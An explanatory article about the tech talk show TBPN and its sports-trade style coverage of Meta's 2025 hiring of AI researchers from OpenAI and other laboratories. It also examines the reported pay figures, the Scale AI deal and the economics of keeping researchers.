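# TBPN's coverage of the 2025 AI talent war and Meta Superintelligence Labs

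## What is TBPN, and what happened in the 2025 contest for AI researchers?

TBPN, short for Technology Business Programming Network, is a live internet talk show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays present from a studio in Los Angeles for three hours every weekday. The show drew wide notice in the summer of 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was hiring AI researchers away from its rivals with reported offers of many millions of dollars a year. Coogan and Hays covered the moves as a sports channel covers player transfers, with graphics stamped "TRADED". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost the most staff in the first weeks of the contest. It bought the show in April 2026.

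### The show

Neither host came from journalism. Coogan had co-founded Soylent, a meal-replacement brand in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was an investor, and then Lucy, which sells nicotine pouches. Hays had founded Party Round, a tool for startups raising money. In October 2024 they began filming a weekly show called the Technology Brothers Podcast in a dark room at the Jonathan Club, a members' club in downtown Los Angeles. Early on, they printed out posts from the social network X and read them aloud. Roush (2026), in *What's behind the TBPN tech biz talk show*, quotes Fast Company's explanation that whoever had written a post would probably share the clip with their own followers, and more often than not they did.

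In Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026), Dylan Abruscato, who joined as the show's president in 2025, recalled that the hosts went from one episode a week to three, then to five, then to five live ones, and finally added guests. He said AI news moved so fast that a recorded episode felt stale by the time it reached listeners. The three-hour daily broadcast started around March 2025. The hosts took the name TBPN in the same month, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026). They had been live every day for only about three months when Meta's hiring became news.

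By 2026 the three-hour show followed a regular order. In the first hour, Coogan and Hays react to the day's news and to online posts about it. The second hour usually has one or two interviews with well-known executives. In the third, the hosts talk briefly with a series of founders who have just raised money or released a product, and they bang a giant gong to celebrate the larger funding rounds. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Altman have been guests.

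Coogan and Hays mostly comment on news that other people have gathered. Coogan told Television Academy that preparation is largely reading original reporting in The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, The Economist and independent newsletters. Abruscato said that when a company offers the show an exclusive story, the team sends it on to a newspaper or to Bloomberg and invites the company to discuss it on air afterwards. The show's 2025 coverage could therefore easily repeat mistakes in the day's reporting.

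TBPN's audience is small by television standards. In April 2026 Michigan Public counted about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, and two months later Abruscato said the show had around 70,000 unique viewers a day across all platforms. Abruscato called the talent war a "huge driver" of the show's growth, and both counts came after it, so the audience was probably smaller in June 2025. Abruscato described the typical viewer as a founder, an investor or an early startup employee, and The Information, a technology news site, also found that the show had a following among these groups.

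TBPN's appeal came partly from its polish and partly from its hosts' outlook. Coogan had been tinkering with cameras since childhood, and the programme looks more like cable television than a video call between two people. Elizabeth Spiers, a media strategist who co-founded the website Gawker, told Michigan Public that the hosts generally believe most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society, and that their coverage reflects this. Viewers who work in the industry could watch people who knew its gossip and liked its products. TBPN is often described as a SportsCenter for Silicon Valley, after the ESPN news programme, and the comparison refers to the hosts' fan-like enthusiasm as much as to the format.

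### Why a few dozen people seemed to matter

Meta entered the summer of 2025 behind its rivals in AI. Its newest family of models, Llama 4, had disappointed, and critics accused the company of publishing misleading test scores for it. Meta had repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek all had "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, but Meta did not. Fortune (2025), which reported these problems at the start of July, added that Meta expected to spend $64 billion to $72 billion that year on AI data centres.

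That last number helps explain the pay, since a package of $100 million would come to about 0.15 percent of Meta's planned spending for the year. A data centre is also of little use to a company whose researchers cannot train a good model in it, and few people had a record of doing so. Industry insiders told Fortune's Sharon Goldman that fewer than 1,000 research scientists worldwide had the qualifications to build the most advanced large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. That figure is a guess, and nobody has published a count. If it was roughly right, and most of the 1,000 already had good jobs, a rival might well have been able to hire only a few dozen in one summer.

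Meta also lacked reasoning models, and several of the researchers it pursued had built them. They knew which approaches had worked and which had wasted months. One successful hire could also bring others, since researchers tend to follow one another. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, pointed out that more than 19 OpenAI employees had followed Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, to the startup Thinking Machines.

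Some people doubted the plan would work. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, argued that top researchers choose a laboratory for its prestige and that high pay does not keep them at a company their peers look down on. "Aura is not for sale," Meijer told Goldman. One researcher said people distrusted Meta after it laid off about 3,600 employees earlier in the year. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures who had spoken to several people Zuckerberg approached, said some had turned Meta down for OpenAI or Anthropic. But Das thought more researchers were "mercenary" than would admit it.

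### June: the Scale deal and the first offers

By early June, Zuckerberg was recruiting in person for a new team of about 50, reportedly at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. The team's stated aim was to build superintelligence, a loose term for AI far more capable than people at most intellectual work.

The first large move came on 12 June, when Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for 49 percent of the company, and Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta. Scale hires workers to label and check the data used to train AI systems, and its customers included OpenAI and Google. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, reported that Wang would stay on Scale's board while another executive, Jason Droege, served as interim chief. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), Meta's shares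 carried no voting rights, and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to move. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) valued Wang's own cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion.

People in the industry call this kind of deal a reverse acquihire. In an ordinary acquihire, a large company buys a small one mainly to get its staff. In the reverse kind, the large company hires the leaders, pays the investors for a stake or for a licence to the technology, and leaves the startup as a separate business. Microsoft had done this with Inflection AI, Google with Character.AI and Amazon with Adept. The attraction is partly legal. ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* explained that a 49 percent stake is less than the controlling interest that might bring in government regulators, although Axios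 warned that regulators could object anyway.

On 17 June, Bloomberg's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) reported Altman's claim, made on his brother's podcast Uncapped, that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of up to $100 million, plus even larger annual pay. He said "so far none of our best people" had accepted. Meta disputed the figure, as did at least one of the people it hired.

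A headline about a "$100 million offer" could refer to either a signing bonus or a grant of company shares, which are very different promises. A signing bonus is a payment for joining, separate from salary, that the new employee typically gets at or near the start. Most of a senior researcher's pay is instead in shares that vest, which means the employee receives them in instalments for as long as he or she stays. If Meta grants a researcher $100 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and the researcher leaves after one year, he or she keeps $25 million worth at the original share price and forfeits the rest. The value of the shares also changes with the share price in the meantime.

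Shares also differ in how easily their owner can turn them into cash. Meta's shares are liquid because they trade on a stock exchange, and an employee can normally sell them soon after they vest. OpenAI was a private company in 2025, so its employees generally had to wait for it to arrange a sale. This gave Meta an advantage even if a rival's shares might be worth as much on paper. Das told Goldman that Zuckerberg was calling people and offering at least $2 million a year, mostly in shares. One AI researcher called that amount "not outrageous at all". Das later wrote that candidates at the big laboratories were hearing figures of $10 million a year or more in "liquid money".

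For comparison, Fortune (2025) put the median annual pay of a research scientist at Meta at around $400,000, within a range of $305,000 to $581,000. Shares and bonuses could double or triple Meta engineers' salaries. Even so, the recruiting offers were many times what most of the recruits' new colleagues earned.

### The last week of June

Researchers began leaving OpenAI in earnest about a week after Altman's remark. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025) summarised reports that by 26 June Meta had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office only at the end of 2024. The three had previously worked together on computer vision at Google DeepMind, so they were changing employers as a group for the second time in under a year. The same reports named a fourth recruit, Trapit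 Bansal, who had played a key part in OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models.

On Friday 27 June, Meta signed four more researchers: Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren. The Information broke the story the next day, and a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune confirmed it through people who knew about the hires. Reuters (2025) reported the four names but said it could not immediately verify them. By then, at least eight people had recently left OpenAI.

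Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff on Slack that same Saturday, in a message obtained by WIRED. *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025) quotes him as saying the losses felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Chen told employees that he, Altman and other leaders were working "around the clock" to talk to those with offers. OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" (revising pay) and looking for "creative ways" to reward its best people. Chen promised to fight for everyone, but not "at the price of fairness to others", presumably because a large raise for one researcher with an outside offer would be hard to justify to a colleague without one.

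Seven other research leaders added notes to the message. One wrote that staff who got exploding offers, which lapse unless accepted quickly, should tell the recruiters to back off, since "it's not nice to pressure people" over such an important decision. Because the memo was written to persuade staff to stay, it is poor evidence of how Meta's recruiters behaved. It does show that OpenAI's management took the losses seriously enough to change what it paid, eleven days after Bloomberg reported Altman's assurance that none of the best people were leaving.

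### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg announced the result of the hiring in a memo to Meta's employees on Monday 30 June. Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025) is time-stamped 11:39 a.m. Los Angeles time, within an hour of the start of TBPN's usual broadcast. Meta would combine all its AI work in one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). The division included the teams that built the Llama models, the AI product teams, FAIR (the company's long-standing research laboratory) and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. Zuckerberg wanted the new laboratory to reach the front of the field "in the next year or so".

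Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, would lead the division with him and run AI products and applied research. To get Friedman and his business partner Daniel Gross, Meta had reportedly arranged to buy a stake in their investment fund, again of 49 percent. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, noted that Wang was not a computer scientist and might not be popular with the scientists already at Meta.

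The memo, which Fortune printed in full, also listed eleven new researchers and their credits. Seven had worked on OpenAI's models, among them Bansal and the four who had signed on the Friday. Two came from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a startup that makes AI voices. Their credits included products that Meta was trying to catch up with, such as GPT-4o, the o-series of reasoning models and Google's Gemini. The three researchers from Zurich were not on the list, though The Decoder reported that Beyer had confirmed their move.

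Altman responded in a message to OpenAI's staff, conceding that Meta had hired "a few great people" but saying it had failed to get the people it most wanted and "had to go quite far down their list", according to Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*. Around the same time, OpenAI gave its entire staff a week off, which Gizmodo interpreted as a retreat in the middle of the fight for talent.

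Meta's recruiting continued through July and extended beyond OpenAI. Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's AI models, accepted a package that Bloomberg put at $200 million over several years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* noted that this was more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. On 30 July, in the prepared remarks for Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that the company was building an "elite, talent-dense team" and that its recruits would have "unparalleled compute." The new laboratory's chief scientist was Shengjia Zhao, who had signed with Meta less than five weeks earlier.

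## How did TBPN report job moves as sports trades?

On 30 June 2025, the day Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, TBPN posted a picture of Jiahui Yu on X with the word "TRADED" underneath. Yu was one of four OpenAI researchers whose move to Meta had become news the previous Saturday. According to The Ringer's *The Summer of Free AI-gency*, someone replied with a stock photo of a burning LeBron James basketball jersey, edited to show Yu's name and OpenAI's logo. Cleveland fans had burned James's jerseys when he left for Miami in 2010.

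A few days later the show posted "BREAKING NEWS" about a "FREE AGENT", Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He had founded SSI with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. The show announced that Gross had "entered the trade portal" and was rumoured to be "taking his talents to Meta". James used almost the same phrase about Miami. The term "trade portal" mixes up professional trades and the transfer portal, through which American college athletes change universities. On 3 July, The Information (2025) reported that SSI had confirmed Gross's departure and that Sutskever had become chief executive.

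Tyler Cosgrove, the show's intern, probably made the Yu post. In the transcript of TBPN's 30 June episode, one host called the "traded" post a "banger" and started to credit it to Tyler before the conversation moved on. Coogan later congratulated him on its roughly 4,000 likes. Neither host mentioned whether Cosgrove had designed the picture, written the words or thought of the joke, and the exchange came before the Gross notice.

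Before the picture appeared, Hays had written a post imagining AI companies trading researchers the way National Basketball Association (NBA) teams trade players. A viewer in the live chat reminded the hosts of it. In the post, OpenAI would send researchers to Anthropic and throw in a couple of 2026 graduates from the University of Waterloo.

### The broadcast of 30 June

Coogan said the hosts were spending an hour of the episode on one story "because it's fun stuff". It began as a headline about Mark Chen's memo to OpenAI's staff, which the hosts called "Mark on Mark violence", after Chen and Zuckerberg. The next item was Nikita Bier's move to X as head of product. Bier had previously sold apps to Facebook and Discord. The hosts announced "a trade deal" and rang the gong. They rang it again for a Chinese carmaker's orders, so the gong was a general form of applause.

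Hays then read out a post by an X user called Toucan comparing Yu's move to the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's. Toucan wrote that Real Madrid had spent 80 million to sign Ronaldo from Manchester United and that Meta had paid 100 million to sign Yu from OpenAI, then added, "Finally, the 9 figure nerd trading market has emerged." Neither host questioned the price at that point. Coogan laughed and went into an advertisement for Ramp, which issues corporate cards, saying that anyone on a hiring spree would need some.

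Coogan next read aloud WIRED's report on the memo, stopping every few sentences to discuss it with Hays. A comparison between OpenAI's shares and Meta's more liquid ones led to an advertisement for the brokerage Public, and a story about Facebook hiring from Google led to one for the design software Figma. Coogan then moved on to a Wall Street Journal article about "The List", Zuckerberg's file of researchers he hoped to hire, and jokingly added his own name, Hays's and Cosgrove's to the list.

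Around noon, Hays broke in with news of Zuckerberg's memo, as reported by Kylie Robison of WIRED. He read out the names and credits of seven of the eleven new researchers and skipped the rest. He concluded that these were important people, contrary to what Altman had told everyone, and noticed that Gross was missing from the memo. Coogan wanted more trade posters, but then objected that the hiring was "not much of a trade deal", just poaching. Hays still hit the gong for "like 20 researchers".

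The facts in that hour came from WIRED, The Wall Street Journal and posts on X. Coogan and Hays mostly added comparisons between reports, for example by comparing Altman's assurance with the names in the memo. Coogan also doubted the $100 million signing bonus, based on remarks the analyst Dylan Patel had made on another podcast. He still used the figure later in the broadcast, when he read that Apple had agreed to spend nearly $250 million on a Formula One film and added that this was "more than two AI researchers".

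Robison joined the show at 2:21:13 and stayed for about ten minutes. She described four days of work, which began on Friday with her report on a research paper that OpenAI was holding back. The four departures followed on Saturday. Her editor wrote up Chen's memo on Sunday, and the list of hires came on Monday.

Coogan asked how reliable the $100 million figure was. Robison answered that The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, which had both printed it, had rigorous standards and must have had good evidence. She had not seen the number herself and would want to see an offer letter before using it. She also doubted that anyone was getting the money all at once, and expected it to be paid over time and to depend on the recipient staying. This was the episode's most careful treatment of the figure, because she distinguished what she had seen from what she was taking on trust.

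Robison knew less about the people missing from Meta's list. She had tried unsuccessfully to find out whether Gross was going to Meta. Her explanation for the absence of three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office, which she called "pure speculation", was that European Union laws made it awkward to employ them immediately. This was a weak guess, since Switzerland is not in the EU. She expected Zuckerberg to keep hiring, mostly from the top laboratories, and said she would be impressed if he hired anyone of Sutskever's ability. The hosts finished by offering to advise her if the bidding spread to journalists, and she told them they could take a percentage.

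The interview produced almost no new facts about the hires, but it was useful because the reporter explained how she got her information. About two hours earlier, viewers had heard Toucan's price for Yu read out as though it were settled. The show did sometimes break news. The Ringer mentions an exclusive TBPN interview that July with Soham Parekh, an engineer who admitted to holding three or four startup jobs at once.

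### Before and after the "TRADED" post

The sports talk had started at least eleven days earlier. On 19 June, TBPN spent more than half an hour on Meta's approach to Gross and Nat Friedman. The hosts read out a post that compared the prices of the Los Angeles Lakers, at $10 billion, and Meta's AI leadership team, at $15 billion. They got the news of the approach from The Information. *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross*, by Huang and Weinberg, cited a person familiar with the discussions. One host wondered what "advanced talks" meant, and whether the parties were past the coffee meeting, but he still wanted to ring the gong. The other objected that they tried not to do that for advanced talks. The first answered that "scoops are scoops", and they rang it.

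The hosts were less certain of the outcome than their use of the gong suggests. One called the story "very rumor mill" and said Friedman and Gross might instead become advisers or join Meta's board, or Meta might buy SSI outright. The other said he understood that some of the money in Friedman and Gross's fund was Zuckerberg's, but he gave no source and admitted he did not know whether this was common knowledge.

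The next day, TBPN reported that Meta had indeed tried to buy SSI, allegedly for its last valuation of $32 billion, and had ended up hiring Gross. The hosts named no outlet for this and called it part of a "rolling series" of scoops. Coogan and Hays had already announced the $45 million country house of Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, as the day's biggest Meta story. They spent a few minutes on SSI before returning to the house, which was the item they rang the gong for.

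On 1 July TBPN led with the news that Apple was considering Anthropic or OpenAI to power its voice assistant, Siri. Coogan said a better Siri was now possible, but not with Apple's existing team. The hosts then showed the market values of the seven largest technology companies as a "horse race". Meta was sixth, but Coogan said it did not feel like a sixth-placed company given its team and that week's moves. The newsletter writer Shawn Wang, known as Swyx, came on to discuss Meta's recruiting and how well OpenAI could withstand it.

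In a shorter item on 2 July, TBPN's hosts read out Altman's line, from his reply to Meta, that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". They also read out a count by the investor Deedy Das showing that all eleven of Meta's named hires were immigrants, seven of them from China. Hays said the "great power conflict" was "wildly entertaining" to watch, and that many of the people involved were getting "maxed out contracts". Coogan thought the stakes were high but that nobody would be badly hurt, since losing might mean having $10 billion instead of $100 billion. That helps explain why he and Hays felt free to treat it as a game. In the same episode they reported that Microsoft was cutting 9,000 jobs, but they discussed those cuts as a clue to where the market was heading.

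Das was the next guest. Coogan told him the show had reacted to almost every one of his posts, and Hays thanked him for being "a core contributor". Much of what the show reported about job moves came from people like Das, who follow the industry closely on X and have a stake in it.

A week later, the segments listed for TBPN's 9 July episode no longer included any researcher's move. They did include two other departures, Linda Yaccarino's as chief executive of X and Christian Horner's from the Red Bull Formula One team. By 16 July, TBPN was spending about half an hour on which AI product Zuckerberg would launch next.

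On 30 June, Hays joked that Zuckerberg should build a tool that made researchers choose between pairs of their colleagues, and Coogan brought up a score based on how often other scientists cite a person's papers. At the end of July, they published the Metis List, a ranking of the world's top 100 AI researchers. TBPN Digest's *TBPN launches the Metis List, ranking the world's top 100 AI researchers* (2025), a summary of that day's episode, explains that the team started with the 5,000 leading researchers on Google Scholar and narrowed them down with help from contacts at the big laboratories. Some of these experts gave rankings in the style of Elo, the chess rating system, but did not want their names published. The list was partly a joke and put Alan Turing, who died in 1954, in sixth place. The team also planned trading cards linked to researchers' moves.

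A second version on 13 August had 128 names. TBPN Digest's *TBPN Metis List expands to 128 AI researchers* (2025) gives OpenAI 24 of them, Google DeepMind 23, Anthropic 22 and Thinking Machines 12. Noam Shazeer of Google replaced Sutskever at the top, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had been in the top ten, dropped off the list. The summary is not wholly reliable, since it places Sutskever at OpenAI, which he left in 2024. It also reports that some teams asked TBPN to take them off the list because outside attention brings recruiters. If so, people inside the laboratories thought the show's coverage could affect hiring.

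The subject came up less often after that. One episode opened with reactions to Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-generated video, and its show notes list an interview in which the anonymous OpenAI employee roon discussed talent acquisition. A later episode had a segment of under six minutes on Meta's AI job cuts.

### How well the comparison fits

Others compared AI researchers to athletes before TBPN did. The Ringer's Katie Baker traced the comparison back to December 2024, when Naveen Rao, the head of AI at the software company Databricks, said that finding a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James". The Wall Street Journal compared AI specialists with NBA free agents in the same week as the "TRADED" post. The investor Sarah Guo observed that some people were now negotiating researchers' pay for a fee, as athletes' agents do. Baker thought the comparison made sense "if you squint", and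 extended it by describing Apple as a team in a rebuilding year and Anthropic as one that believes defence wins championships. In her view, AI companies resemble sports franchises because they have famous rivalries, odd personalities and staff who have known one another for years.

The sports-trade comparison works much less well as a description of the deals, as Toucan's post comparing Yu with Ronaldo shows. Real Madrid's 80 million was a transfer fee paid to Manchester United, which held Ronaldo's contract, and his wages were separate. The alleged $100 million would have gone to Yu, and OpenAI would have got nothing. There was also no public evidence that Meta had offered Yu that amount. It was Altman's figure for the largest offers to OpenAI staff, and he had not named anyone.

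| Type of move | Who has to agree | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| NBA trade | Both teams, but usually not the player | The teams mainly swap players and future draft picks |
| Football transfer | Both clubs and the player | The old club gets a fee, and the player gets wages from the new one |
| Yu's move to Meta | Meta and Yu | Yu |
| Google's deal with Windsurf | Google, Windsurf and the staff who moved | Windsurf gets licence fees, and the staff get pay |

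The hosts noticed much of this themselves. On 30 June Hays called Meta's hiring a "non-consensual trade deal" in which Zuckerberg took a dozen of a rival's best people for nothing. OpenAI was the unwilling party, whereas in an NBA trade it is often the player. Coogan said everyone in technology is a free agent at all times, because no contract can hold an employee for five years. He imagined a football player changing teams at half-time. Free agency is the better analogy, and the show's label for Gross was more accurate than its label for Yu. Roon had a separate objection about the know-how that researchers take with them.

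The phrase "maxed out contracts" was also misleading. In the NBA, a maximum contract is the most that league rules let a team pay one player, and a salary cap restricts the team's total spending, partly to stop the richest owner from buying all the best players. Meta faced no such limits, and one of WIRED's sources, whom Coogan quoted on air, said that for top talent "the sky's the limit".

Reverse acquihires, such as Meta's deal with Scale AI, come closer to a transfer fee. Another took place that July at Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant. OpenAI had reportedly bid $3 billion for the startup in April, but Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*, reported on 11 July that Google had struck a licensing deal instead. According to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*, Google paid roughly $2.4 billion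 for a non-exclusive licence and hired the founders, Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen, along with some of their research staff, but took no shares. The hires went to work mainly with Google DeepMind. Three days later another startup, Cognition, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) reported that most of the 250 employees had stayed.

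In this deal, the company that lost the people did get money, as Manchester United had. But the $2.4 billion covered both the licence and the recruits' pay, so nobody outside the deal can work out a fee for Mohan or anyone else. The founders ran the company that was selling and were also the main thing Google wanted. A startup that loses its founders may not recover as easily as a football club that sells its best player, because the club keeps its management and can spend the fee on a replacement. Coogan made a similar point on 16 July about Character.AI, whose leaders Google had hired the year before. He called that deal a "zombie acquihire" and doubted that the company could still raise billions to train its own models. He also called what was left of it a "ghost ship", then said that was rude, because the employees seemed to be running it fine.

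## How did the show explain Meta's offers, and was it right?

On 30 June 2025, Coogan and Hays tried to explain why Meta could offer so much and why OpenAI would struggle to respond. Their reasoning about incentives has mostly held up better than their numbers.

### Meta's cash and Zuckerberg's votes

Coogan told TBPN's viewers that Zuckerberg had $100 billion in free cash flow to spend every year. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company pays its running costs and invests in buildings and equipment. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) put Meta's free cash flow for 2025 at $43.6 billion, less than half of Coogan's figure. Adding back the $64 billion to $72 billion that Meta planned to spend on data centres gives $108 billion to $116 billion, so Coogan probably meant Meta's cash flow before that spending. Meta could not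 spend all of that cash on pay, because the new researchers needed the data centres.

Even so, Meta was much richer than OpenAI. Ten researchers at $100 million each would cost $1 billion, or about 2 percent of Meta's free cash flow for the year. Coogan read out a post by the investor Bill Gurley, who marvelled that OpenAI, already planning to lose $7 billion that year, was thinking of raising pay.

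Coogan guessed that the hiring spree would cost about $1 billion, which he compared with the $20 billion "hole" of Meta's virtual reality spending. His guest Will Brown, a reinforcement learning researcher who had worked at Morgan Stanley, reminded him of Meta's $14.3 billion Scale AI deal. Including that deal brought the total to about three-quarters of Coogan's virtual reality figure.

Coogan also said that Zuckerberg controlled enough votes to ignore shareholders who wanted higher profits sooner. This was correct, since Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. But he hardly needed that control that week, because Meta's share price reached a record during the broadcast. Hays and Coogan joked that a half-percent rise, which they valued at $5 billion, would pay for 50 researchers. A higher share price doesn't give Meta cash, but it does let the company offer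 the same value with fewer shares.

### The $100 million figure

Coogan's doubts about the $100 million signing bonus came from Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel suspected the story had changed in the retelling. He could believe that a researcher might make $100 million over several years from shares that rose in value, but not that anyone got it on the first day without conditions. Hays added that the researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office had publicly denied receiving such a bonus. However, WIRED's article about Chen's memo cited several OpenAI sources with direct knowledge of the offers who confirmed the number.

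The Zurich denial covered only three people, and Altman had spoken of bonuses of "up to" $100 million. Better evidence came the next day, when Hays read out a new WIRED report on TBPN. It said that some offers reached $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million of total pay in the first year, compared with $75 million if the pay were split evenly. Coogan thought the report made Altman look honest. It did support him on the size of the offers, but a year's total pay is not the same as a signing bonus. Meta could therefore dispute the bonus, and OpenAI's sources could confirm the $100 million figure, without either being dishonest.

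Coogan had also mentioned a theory that Altman gave the number so that candidates who thought $100 million was the going rate would be disappointed when Meta offered $15 million. Coogan recognized that the publicity could help Meta too, since more researchers would take Zuckerberg's call. There was no direct evidence for the theory, and it doesn't account for the risk that Altman's own staff could hear the number and ask him to match it.

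Later figures were larger and no easier to check. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta in October 2025 for a package that The Next Web reported as $1.5 billion over six years. Albergotti (2026) reported his departure about eleven months later in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. If the package was real and vested evenly, Tulloch would have received about $230 million at the original share price and given up the rest. The distinction Patel drew on a podcast in June 2025 would then have made a difference of well over $1 billion for Tulloch.

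### Paying people to stay

Hays explained OpenAI's problem by imagining a small team of researchers. Meta makes one of them a huge offer, and OpenAI responds with a huge grant of shares. The others, who never took Meta's call, now want to know whether that is their market value too, and they can point out that they were loyal. Coogan asked on their behalf why the company was paying mercenaries more than missionaries. Hays added that anyone who had heard from a Meta recruiter months ago now had a reason to mention it and wait for a manager to ask what it would take to keep them.

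In his example, a researcher is happy at OpenAI and has $80 million of its stock, but Meta offers $150 million over the next few years in shares that are easy to sell. The gain from moving depends heavily on how much of the $80 million has vested, which Hays did not specify, because the researcher would forfeit the rest. The figures below assume that neither share price changes and that OpenAI had promised nothing more.

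| Share of the $80 million already vested | Lost by leaving | Gain from moving to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | $70 million |
| Half | $40 million | $110 million |
| All | Nothing | $150 million |

To match Meta's $150 million, OpenAI would need to add at least $70 million in shares to the researcher's unvested $80 million. If nine colleagues demanded the same raise, the total cost would be $700 million. If he valued a dollar of OpenAI stock at only 80 cents because the shares are hard to sell, OpenAI would have to raise his holding to $187.5 million, an increase of $107.5 million. But if he expected OpenAI's value to double, his unvested shares would become worth $160 million, and he would do better to stay even without a raise.

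The hosts disagreed about how much liquidity mattered. Coogan thought private banks would gladly lend a researcher the money for a $50 million house against $100 million of OpenAI stock. Hays replied that OpenAI had still not managed to become a for-profit company, and that being rich without having cash would always create some tension. Hays had the better argument, because a researcher who borrowed against the shares would have money to spend but would still bear the loss if they fell.

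Chen's concern for fairness in his memo suggests that OpenAI's managers had the same worry. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI lost staff over colleagues' raises. In April 2026 The Next Web put OpenAI's retention rate for researchers at 67 percent and Google DeepMind's at 78 percent, but people leave for many other reasons.

Luke Metz's career shows how often a researcher can now change jobs. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that he left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, returned in January 2026 and joined Meta in August. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* quoted jokes on X that he was negotiating a new vesting schedule every quarter. The jokes are guesses, because nobody has reported his pay at either company or his reasons for leaving.

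### What a researcher takes along

Roon, the anonymous OpenAI employee, argued that the comparison with athletes was "somewhat wrong". A footballer who changes clubs takes only his own ability, but a researcher also takes what the old laboratory learned from its experiments, including the expensive ones that failed. Economists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people carry in their heads. As Hays pointed out, a researcher cannot simply bring OpenAI's code to Meta, because the law protects trade secrets. But it is much harder to stop someone from remembering that a method did not work.

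Roon compared this to one landowner's well draining oil from under a neighbour's land. A company has less reason to spend $1 billion finding out which training methods work if a rival can get much of the benefit by hiring one person for $100 million. Roon concluded that AI companies would invest far too little in research, and that consumers might therefore gain from noncompete agreements, which temporarily bar departing employees from working for a rival.

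Coogan first objected that noncompetes would drastically lower the pay of researchers like roon. Hays added that AI companies would have to leave California, where courts generally refuse to enforce them, and Coogan doubted that researchers would move with the companies. Roon's argument also suited his employer, which was losing people. Consumers can also benefit when knowledge spreads. Coogan brought up the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google invented but could not keep to itself. Google's researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it.

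Events since then have not settled the question. Roon's argument concerns spending on research, which companies seldom report in enough detail to test it. Meta's planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026 is weak evidence against underinvestment, because most of it was for infrastructure, which departing employees cannot take with them. Google DeepMind enforces noncompetes of six to twelve months, on full salary, and has a higher retention rate than OpenAI, as roon would predict, but the two companies differ in many other ways.

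Coogan used Llama 4 to illustrate what tacit knowledge could be worth. In what he called a naive reading, a top OpenAI researcher at Meta would have told the team to worry less about the scale of pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. They would also have advised putting more work into reinforcement learning and releasing a reasoning model. This is plausible, but the advice was no secret, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, about seven months before Llama 4. A recruit's value would have been in knowing how to make the method work.

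Swyx, who discussed Llama 4 on the show the next day, had heard a different explanation. He repeated rumours that Meta had tried to copy DeepSeek's design when building Behemoth, its largest model, and that it "just didn't work". He also said that Meta's lawyers had restricted the data its researchers could use. An experienced recruit might have helped with the design but could have done little about the data restrictions.

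### The precedent of Facebook and Google

Hays struggled to find a precedent for what Meta was doing. He thought of Apple's hiring from Xerox's research centre around 1980, and of the investor Ken Griffin's hiring from Enron, although Enron had already collapsed. He settled on 2010 and 2011, when Facebook recruited Google staff who worked on advertising, search, Android and the social network Google+. Hays said that Zuckerberg had offered mid-level engineers tens of millions of dollars in stock and that Google had to raise pay. The next day he added that Zuckerberg had gone on to build "the greatest ad engine of all time".

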